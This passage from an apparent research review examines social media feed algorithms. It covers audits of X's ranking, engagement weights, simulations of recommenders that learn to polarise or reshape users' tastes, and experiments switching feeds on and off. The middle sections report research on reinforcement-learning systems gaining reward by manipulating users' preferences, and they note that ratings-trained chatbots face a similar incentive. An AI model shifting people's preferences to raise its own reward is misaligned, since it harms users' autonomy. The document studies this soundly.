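In the audit's sample, Twitter's algorithm showed readers a larger share of political posts from their opponents than the chronological feed did. An earlier version of the audit, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, put that share at 16 per cent in the algorithmic feeds and 11 per cent in the chronological feeds. The share from their own side barely changed, at 50 and 48 per cent. Many of the opponents' posts were angry, and ranking posts by readers' stated preferences would have removed some of them.

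The Twitter audit complicates the argument that quick reactions produce bias and careful choices correct it. Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group, but in the Twitter audit people's considered answers favoured their own political group. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own side in politics may be partly deliberate.

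The feed based on what users said they wanted might favour their own side less if there were more posts to choose from. Each participant rated only about 18 different posts, roughly half of them picked by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote. The rule for ties also mattered, because people said yes to about eleven of the 18 posts, often more than the feed had room for. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer gave people extra content from their own side.

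### Comparing the feed with people's values

Milli and colleagues asked about individual posts, but in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people what mattered to them in life. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated their priorities among 19 basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and preserving nature. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed.

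The researchers then took the posts from accounts each person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in For You, an effect they call amplification. They left out posts from strangers, so any tilt they found must come from how X selected among posts from accounts the user had chosen. The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts expressing obedience to rules, the security of society and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for others.

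To compare this pattern with a person's own priorities, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. The table shows an invented example with five values.

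| Value | Ines's ranking | Ranking by amplification | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nature | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Independence | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tradition | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Obeying rules | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 24)/(5 × 24) = −0.2. The algorithm promotes tradition, which Ines ranks low, and neglects nature, which she ranks high, but it also promotes caring, her highest priority. The correlation is only weakly negative, far from a reversal of her values.

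In the study, people's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values common among the accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values X amplified. So people had chosen accounts that fitted their values fairly well, but the algorithm's selection from those accounts slightly favoured values they held less strongly. Most of what they saw in For You may still have fitted their values, because the algorithm was selecting from posts that generally did.

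The correlation between participants' values and the values the algorithm amplified was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, although both groups followed accounts that matched their values equally well. A preregistered replication found similar correlations of −0.20 and 0.04, respectively. Democrats perceived a worse fit between the algorithm and their values than Republicans did, but participants in general overestimated the fit.

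Some press accounts went further than the paper. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the 715 users as randomly selected, but the researchers recruited them to fill quotas. It also says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues found the reverse for most engagement. The values in posts people liked correlated with their own at 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and for reposts the figures were 0.41 and 0.28. Only replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

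404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) gives the sample size and the share of replies correctly, but its headline describes a finding about values as one about "ragebait", posts meant to make people angry. Epstein and colleagues did not measure anger, though Milli and colleagues did in their study of the 2023 feed.

### From an objection to more of the same

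Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the mismatch. Suppose Ines sees a post claiming that nobody needs to wash rice, and replies that this is nonsense. X logs a reply. After training on that record, the scoring model rates her as more likely to reply to similar posts, so the ranking program moves them up her feed. She objects to some of those too, and X logs more replies to such posts.

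This loop can have much effect only if replies count heavily in the ranking, and the formula Twitter published in 2023 suggests that they did. Epstein and colleagues put the weight of a reply at up to 27 times that of a like. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* quotes a reading of the published file in which a reply is worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. On that reading, a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets. Twitter had already revised the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* appeared, which may explain why the two figures for likes differ.

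Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement Epstein and colleagues recorded, but a large weight can make a rare action important. If each reply counted 27 and every other action counted 1, replies would provide roughly two-thirds of the total score.

The evidence that people reply to posts they object to is weaker. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded from 149 people, about 65 (6.8 per cent) were replies. The correlations for replies are close to zero, and they concern the values in the original post, not whether the reply was hostile. Epstein and colleagues do cite earlier work by Mochon and Schwartz on a "confrontation effect", in which people engage more with posts that go against their ideology.

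Neither study observed the loop itself. Epstein and colleagues collected each feed first and recorded replies over the next 24 hours, so those replies could not have shaped that feed. The published amplification estimates also describe the sample as a whole. If the correlations use these shared estimates, as the description of the method suggests, the result for Democrats shows that X's overall selection suited them less well, not that the algorithm had responded to each Democrat's own replies.

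The partisan difference could have other causes. The scoring model learns from all users, and Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across X mainly expressed Republican values. A Democrat who had never replied to anything might still see more of those posts. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The researchers say others still need to test the loop causally. One way would be to give randomly chosen users a ranking with a lower reply weight and see whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

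X may have made a change of this kind. The company did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in a post that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that angry replies did lead to people seeing more of it. According to Bier, X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account is the most direct support for the loop, because X could see how feeds changed. But Bier published no data, and outsiders have not checked his claim.

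Both audits describe older versions of the feed. X released the source code of a new version in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and a major update later that year. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the later code, the ranking still uses likes, replies and reposts as signals, along with mutes and blocks. Measurements from 2023 and 2024 can show what a ranking of this type did, but not how large the effects are now.

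If the loop does operate, it need not involve a lapse of self-control. Ines may be glad on reflection that she spoke up for washed rice, but the ranking wrongly counts her objection as a sign that she wants more such posts. To see fewer of them, she would have to stop objecting or find another way to tell X what she wants. The Knight Institute noted that pressing "not interested" had a high weight in the 2023 formula, so users who knew about it had a fairly strong way to correct their feeds.

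### How far to trust what people say they want

People may give idealised answers in surveys. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for a fictional person, which left them less reason to flatter themselves. The participants said they wanted high-quality news, but they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a rating service, considers unreliable. When building the feed, they gave priority to trustworthiness and diversity but balanced these against entertainment and personal relevance.

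Choosing for someone else removes some of the embarrassment, but without the temptation to read other things, people may put more serious news in another person's feed than they would read themselves. Kim and colleagues also deliberately left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so their study cannot show how common the gap is.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. With the second kind, they felt that they had spent their time better and were better off, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. These results are largely self-reported, but they suggest that what people say they ideally want can contain real information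 about their goals, rather than only a flattering picture of themselves.

A mismatch with someone's values is harder to interpret. A person who cares about preserving nature may open X for football scores. She may also want to know what her opponents are saying, and so want to see posts that conflict with her values. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspected many people want to see a variety of views, though he had no data on this, and that the 19 values might not include this wish. He also worried about "value echo chambers", feeds that show readers only posts they agree with.

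Ranking by the answers Milli and colleagues collected removed posts from the other side, which seems to conflict with Epstein's suspicion. But people can want to hear from opponents in general and still reject the particular posts they are shown, especially when many are insults. Asking about one post at a time also can't show what mix of posts people want. Someone might say yes to each of ten posts from her own side and still not want a feed made up of those ten.

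Because few people answer surveys, a platform that wants to rank by stated preference has to predict most of the answers. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already include such predictions in their rankings, though engagement still dominates. Some platforms have found that using survey answers helps them keep users. A platform that benefits in this way has a commercial reason to ask people what they want, at least until acting on the answers would lead people to spend less time on it.

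## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Asking people what they want protects them only if the feed has not already changed their answers. A company cannot check this by rerunning the past six months with a different feed, so researchers mostly study preference shift in simulations, where they can measure the users' tastes after every recommendation.

### How changing the user can pay

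De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat the recommender and its user as two systems that act on each other. For the user, they write:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t))

Here x(t) is the user's internal state at time t, including her tastes, and y(t) is what the recommender shows her. A recommendation therefore affects both whether she clicks now and, perhaps very slightly, her state when she sees the next one. A myopic system gains nothing from changing her state because it counts only the next response, but a system with a longer planning horizon can gain from it because it counts rewards further ahead.

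A hypothetical app shows a user one post per visit, on topic A or topic C. She always clicks on A posts with probability 0.6. She clicks on the first C post she sees with probability 0.4, but seeing it changes her, and she clicks on later C posts with probability 0.95.

| Visits counted | Expected clicks if the app shows A | Expected clicks if the app shows C | What C is worth by her original tastes |
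|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.95 | 4.0 |

A myopic system picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, but a system that plans over two visits picks C, because 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35 is more than the 1.2 from two posts on A. By her original tastes, two posts on C are worth only 0.8, a third less than two posts on A. Over ten visits, the planner favours C by a wider margin, and the loss by her original tastes grows from 0.4 to 2.0.

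Many planning systems discount later rewards, counting a click on the next visit as only a fraction γ of a click now. Over two visits, A scores 0.6 + 0.6γ and C scores 0.4 + 0.95γ. C scores higher once γ is above about 0.57, so a planner would choose it even with fairly heavy discounting.

This requires no intention to persuade anybody, because the planner adds up clicks, and a click from someone it has changed counts the same as any other. It also doesn't need a record of her tastes. The usual way to train such a system is reinforcement learning, which adjusts software by trial and error towards the choices that have led to the most total reward. If more clicks tend to follow when C appears early, training will make the system show C early.

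In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. They consider a user who has one of two sets of tastes and can change from the first to the second but not back. If the system can get more clicks per step, in the long run, after the change than it ever could without it, then a system that maximises the total of the user's moment-by-moment reactions will cause the change, provided its horizon is long enough. The gain recurs at every later step, so it eventually outweighs the one-time loss from causing the change. In the example above, the loss is 0.2 of a click and the gain is 0.35 per visit.

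But a short horizon is not always safer. In another of their examples, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the feed less, so she clicks less in future. A myopic system will choose the headline every time, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon removes the kinds of influence that harm later engagement, but it also adds kinds that raise it.

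### Readers who become more partisan

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. They say a system is exploiting "user tampering" if its learned choices differ, in any situation, from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the example of topics A and C, the click probability for C would stay at 0.4 in that world and the planner would show A, so showing C counts as tampering.

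This definition doesn't depend on what the software intends. It is also broad, so an app would be tampering if it started a beginner on easy lessons because she would enjoy the harder ones more afterwards.

In the simulation, a reader receives 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five types of reader, who differ in how likely they are to click on each source's posts. The "strong left" reader, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for a post from either of the other sources. Tampering is possible because a reader who sees a post from the opposing side becomes more likely to click on posts from her own, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this idea from research by Christopher Bail and co-authors, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase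 polarisation.

The learning algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans used its simplest form because that form converges on the best available strategy with enough training. A more elaborate version might have settled on a harmless strategy without finding the one with the higher reward.

For left-wing readers, the trained system went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed centrist and left-wing items, and the clicks indicated the type of reader. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these readers rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts to readers who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It could not polarise centrists and kept to posts they already liked. The same phases appeared with four types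 of reader not included in the training.

The second phase loses clicks at first but can gain more later. For the strong-left reader, each right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post would at her original rate, so eight of them lose 2.4 clicks. If they raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75, the next fifteen left-wing posts bring in 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks.

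Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude strategy that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best. It earned nearly as many clicks as the trained system and was much less harmful, so they find it worrying that training kept converging on polarisation. But the comparison doesn't show how many clicks the tampering added, because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and so polarised readers by accident. It therefore can't establish the more hopeful conclusion a company might draw, that it could give up tampering and lose few clicks.

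### Charging the system for the change

One remedy is to judge recommendations by the tastes the user had before the system began to influence her. Designers could model those tastes, freeze the model, and reward the system for the engagement the model predicts rather than her actual engagement. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting a feed that fits her old interests.

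Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a compromise. They keep current engagement in the objective and add two other assessments of the same items:

objective = r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(initial tastes) + ν₂ × r(natural tastes)

Each r is the value of the chosen items according to one set of tastes, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the added terms count. Natural tastes are those the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

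In the example of topics A and C, with only the term for initial tastes, A scores 1.2 + 1.2ν₁ over two visits and C scores 1.35 + 0.8ν₁, so the planner returns to A once ν₁ is above 0.375. The term for natural tastes would protect the user less, because a random feed would show her C half the time and the tastes it produced would already include some of the change.

To test the idea, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Most users' tastes start near 130 degrees, and an item appeals to a user more if it points in a similar direction. The simulation draws on a theory of chosen preferences by the economist Douglas Bernheim and co-authors, so users move over time towards tastes that the feed seems likely to satisfy. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, which lets a recommender score higher with them there. The table gives the results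 for four recommenders, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items by initial tastes | Same items by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drew users into one small region of the circle. What they chose there was worth roughly nothing by the tastes they began with. The myopic recommender moved users the same way, but less far.

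With the penalty, users of the long-horizon system stayed much closer to their initial and natural tastes, as expected, since the training objective now included both. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, which was lower than even the myopic system achieved without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably disagree.

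Carroll and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the method had no direct access to users' tastes. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories containing only what each user saw and chose, then used it both to train new recommenders and to score them. The penalised recommender trained this way had a true total of 15.52 across the three measures, close to the 16.05 for the one trained directly on the simulated users. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. A company could use such a model to compare recommenders before releasing one, but it should be less confident in the model's estimates of how far each would shift its users.

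The model also has to assume how people's choices reflect their tastes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both what someone wants and how rational she is from her behaviour without also assuming something about what counts as a mistake. This matters when the system is penalised for changing users' tastes. If Ines could not stop watching sketches when the system first recorded her clicks, it would mistake that lapse for her initial taste and try to preserve it.

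### Whose preferences count

A penalty on change also applies to changes the user would welcome. If topic C is fermentation, and Ines was glad to discover it, the numbers can be the same as in the first table. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the same mathematical structure can describe manipulation or education, so the numbers alone don't determine which outcome is best. Somebody has to decide whether the user's tastes before, during or after the change should count.

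Their main example is a man called Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates more of the same at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 at the first step, recovers it at the second and gains from the third onwards. No strategy is best by both his original and his later tastes, because the best strategy by the original ones is never to show him such material and by the later ones is always to show it.

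Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might adopt. The table adds what a recommender with each objective would show the user over two visits in the example of topics A and C, assuming her tastes change only if she sees C.

| Objective | Tastes that judge each step | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | C | Rewards making people easier to please |
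| Final reward | Those she has at the end | C | Ignores every objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | A | Can lock in her early tastes |
| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, with no influence on them allowed | A | May rule out almost everything useful |
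| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | A | Still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have | Depends on the baseline | Often allows only doing nothing |

Reinforcement-learning recommenders in effect use the first of these, since each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. Final reward is appealing because people often judge an experience more accurately in retrospect, but it gives the system the most freedom to influence them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. If soothing her worries makes her happier than encouraging better habits, the assistant will soothe them, and she will end up satisfied with a diet that would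 have horrified her at the start. Standard training of chatbots on people's ratings resembles this objective, so it creates a similar incentive.

A system that optimises initial reward gains nothing by making a user easier to please, but it can entrench the tastes the user started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his tastes, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will repeat the same request for as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist.

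An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the other failure. A man longs to be a poet, but becoming one would change his tastes so that he hated the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every day of it at −10.

Natural-shift reward lets a person's tastes develop, but only as they would have without the system. It would still make the poet miserable, and it would still choose clickbait. A reader who has not yet been disappointed by misleading headlines finds each one appealing, so a system that goes by her judgement will keep supplying them. Forbidding all influence solves both problems, but it would also prevent products from making the changes they are designed to make, such as a reading app making children keener on books.

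The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which they call ParetoUD. A strategy is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, whichever of their possible tastes they came to have. From the acceptable strategies, the designer picks one for which no alternative is better by some of those tastes and at least as good by the rest. The system may influence the person, but only in ways that neither their earlier nor their later self would regret compared with having no system. For Bob, the only acceptable strategy is to do nothing.

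How cautious this rule is depends on what the designer counts as "no system". In the example of topics A and C, C is acceptable if the alternative is an empty screen, because by both her original and her changed tastes the user would rather have some posts she clicks on than none. But C fails if the alternative is an ordinary feed that would have shown her A, because by her original tastes C gives her 0.8 instead of 1.2.

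Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either do only what is unambiguously good, which often means doing very little, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to care less about what others think, and about how their preferences form. They discuss the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that covert influence violates autonomy because it leaves people unable to correctly understand why they want something. Learning something or deliberately cultivating a taste does not have this effect. On that view, Ines's new interest in fermentation is her own if she can trace it to what she read and tried. This is more doubtful if she merely saw jars of cabbage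 every evening until they appealed to her.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can express such preferences only indirectly, because it lets a person rate what the system does but not how their own tastes change. This is a serious gap where agency is concerned, because two users can go through the same change in tastes and produce identical clicks even though only one of them thought about the change.

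### When the ranker looks only one step ahead

These dangers would matter less if real recommenders did not plan. De Pasquale and colleagues write that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental and that companies have not yet deployed them widely, but Kasirzadeh and Evans say that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use them. The two accounts may be compatible, because one of the two Facebook papers that Kasirzadeh and Evans cite is about controlling how often a product delivers things to people rather than ordering posts. Some rankers probably use reinforcement learning too, since the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites work from 2023 on raising user retention in a "billion scale" short-video recommender.

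A myopic ranker gains nothing by changing people, but it can still change them by accident. Suppose it shows the user one post on C to collect data on her reaction. After seeing it, she clicks on the next post on C with probability 0.95. Once retrained on that record, the ranker predicts click probabilities of 0.95 for C and 0.6 for A, so it shows her C from then on, as a ranker that planned ahead would.

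The process that selects a ranker can also optimise over a longer period than the ranker itself does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean that an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. An incentive to do this is hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive.

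The first experiment used a simple game in which a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by a whole point. A learner that considers only the current round's reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique in which many learners train in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. Each learner still optimised only for the current round. But learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them. With large populations, cooperation often became the usual behaviour, because selection favoured future benefits that no individual learner was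 optimising for.

Even without an outer round of selection, training a program to ignore future rewards did not reliably make it act short-sightedly. A version of Q-learning that gave future rewards no weight still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too. The learning rule therefore credited the present move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

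The team also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic raises a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who like what they see at the top come back more often. A small neural network predicts what each reader will click on. In one condition, 20 such networks trained together, and every ten steps the procedure copied the most accurate one. The other condition had no copying.

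Copying made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. Networks can become more accurate by predicting people better, by making their interests more predictable or by losing the readers who are hard to predict, and the selection procedure rewarded all of these equally. The extra change appeared only among networks that were more than about 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, readers changed less with copying than without it.

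Krueger and colleagues stress that they programmed the simulated readers to change. They tested whether selection would increase the change, and it did.

Companies also select among rankers, by giving different versions to different users and keeping the one that scores better. Such a test might compare two myopic rankers, one that happens to favour topic A and one that happens to favour topic C. A would win by 0.6 to 0.4 if the test lasted one visit, but C would win by 1.35 to 1.2 if it lasted two. The length of the test thus acts as a planning horizon, even though neither ranker plans ahead. A two-month test, like the Netflix experiment, is long enough for such effects to influence the result.

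This analogy has limits. The simulation copied the best networks every ten steps, while a company usually compares a few versions at a time, so it is less likely to find one that changes people profitably. Its engineers can also look at what each version recommends. But selection pressure accumulates over years of tests, and engineers who are sure their ranker is myopic may not think to check whether it changes people.

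Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. If a learner changes its environment to increase later rewards, the next learner collects them, so selection no longer favours learners that do this. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners in the simple games, but it did not work well in the news simulation. A platform could try something similar by having several rankers take turns with each user, but the news result gives little reason to rely on it.

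### How much depends on the simulated user

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how strongly users respond to recommendations. In the example of topics A and C, that decision affects which topic the system chooses. If seeing C raised the click probability to less than 0.8, instead of 0.95, a system planning over two visits would stay with A. Over ten visits, anything above about 0.62 would be enough for it to choose C. If the effect wore off between visits, the system would never choose C, however many visits it planned for, because the click probability for each post about C would start again from 0.4.

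In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. Its simulated readers see only three sources, and nothing outside the feed affects their opinions. A real reader has friends, a job and other apps, which may change her tastes in other ways or make her harder to predict.

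Simulations can show that ordinary training methods will find a way of changing people that increases the system's reward, if there is one, and that the system may need to look only a little way ahead to do so. Researchers cannot learn from them how much a month of one feed rather than another changes what somebody wants or believes. For that, they need to switch real people's feeds and measure what they want and believe before and after.

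## What happens when real feed algorithms are switched on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help, and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned American users to either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after.

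### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

The polling company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 per cent of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Everyone had an equal chance of being assigned either feed, so about half of each group had to switch. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 returned for the second, and 85 per cent of those said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

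The effect of turning the algorithm on is the difference between those who switched feeds and those who stayed, among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The effect of turning it off is the same difference among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed. The table shows both effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

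| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Index of all attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
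| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the other.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. On single questions, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41 per cent held anti-Zelensky views, compared with 33 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the index is wide, running from 0.04 to 0.21. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to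 compare the groups reliably.

The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise than the one for switching it on, because it is based on three times as many people. Its confidence interval, calculated from its size and P value, is roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone a shift of 0.12, the experiment should have detected it.

### Accounts that stay after the algorithm has gone

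Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The For You feed includes posts from strangers, and a user who likes one can follow its author. From then on, that author's posts also appear in the user's chronological feed.

The researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who gave permission. People who had switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative political activists, at 0.18 standard deviations, and follows of liberal accounts did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

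A smaller group also ran a browser extension that recorded what each feed would show them. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher among people who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched back would therefore see a different chronological feed from the one they had left.

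An invented example shows how a switch-off study can miss such a change. Ines joins X and follows friends and cooks. In her Following feed, two of every 20 posts come from political campaigners. In the algorithmic For You feed, six do. She follows some of these campaigners, so when she returns to Following, five of every 20 posts are theirs. A researcher who recruits her on her first day and turns the algorithm on will measure four more campaigners' posts in every 20. A researcher who recruits her a year later and turns it off will measure only one fewer, and might conclude that the algorithm has little effect.

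Following an account is more deliberate than watching a video to the end, and Ines can undo it. But the algorithm selected the strangers she chose from, and turning it off doesn't give her the list of accounts she would have followed without it. To get closer to that list, she would have to go through the accounts she follows and remember how she found each one. An off switch therefore lets a person control future rankings but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones.

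The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that attitudes changed. The researchers randomised which feed participants saw but not which accounts they followed, so they cannot show that the new accounts changed anyone's mind. Participants were still on their assigned feed when they answered the final survey, so seeing posts from strangers may have been enough to change their attitudes. Nobody switched the algorithm on and later switched it off. The people who switched it off were a different group from those whose views had changed after it was switched on, although a press release from *Nature*, *Social sciences* (2026), describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed.

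The two groups also differed before the experiment. People who started on the chronological feed had usually chosen it deliberately. They were slightly older, and more of them had been to college and used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on traits like these and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that people who reject a default may also differ in ways a survey doesn't record, such as a desire for control. Because For You was the default, many people who started on the chronological feed had probably used it before, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm rather than of first encountering it. Researchers could test persistence more directly by assigning new users to one of the two feeds and, some months later, switching the algorithm off for a random half of those who had it.

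### Facebook and Instagram without their algorithms

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election campaign.

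People spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. Guess and colleagues report that users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

This null result agrees with what happened when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off on X. In both experiments, the people who lost the algorithm had already been using it, and they kept the friends and accounts they had added while using it. The Meta experiment therefore can't rule out that the algorithm had influenced people earlier, but it provides no evidence that it had.

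Turning the algorithm on might have had less effect on Facebook than on X, because the Meta experiment implies that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have. X's ranking showed them slightly more (50 per cent of posts, compared with 47 per cent in the chronological feed). Someone who joined Facebook in 2020 might therefore have come across fewer campaigners with the algorithm than without it.

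Gauthier and colleagues support their explanation with experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also stopped seeing posts from accounts they followed. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivating it before the 2020 election reduced people's self-reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Leaving seems to have more effect than changing the feed, as we would expect if followed accounts have much of the influence. But people who leave also lose groups, advertisements and arguments with relatives, so these experiments don't show which of these losses caused the effects.

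### Rabbit holes on YouTube

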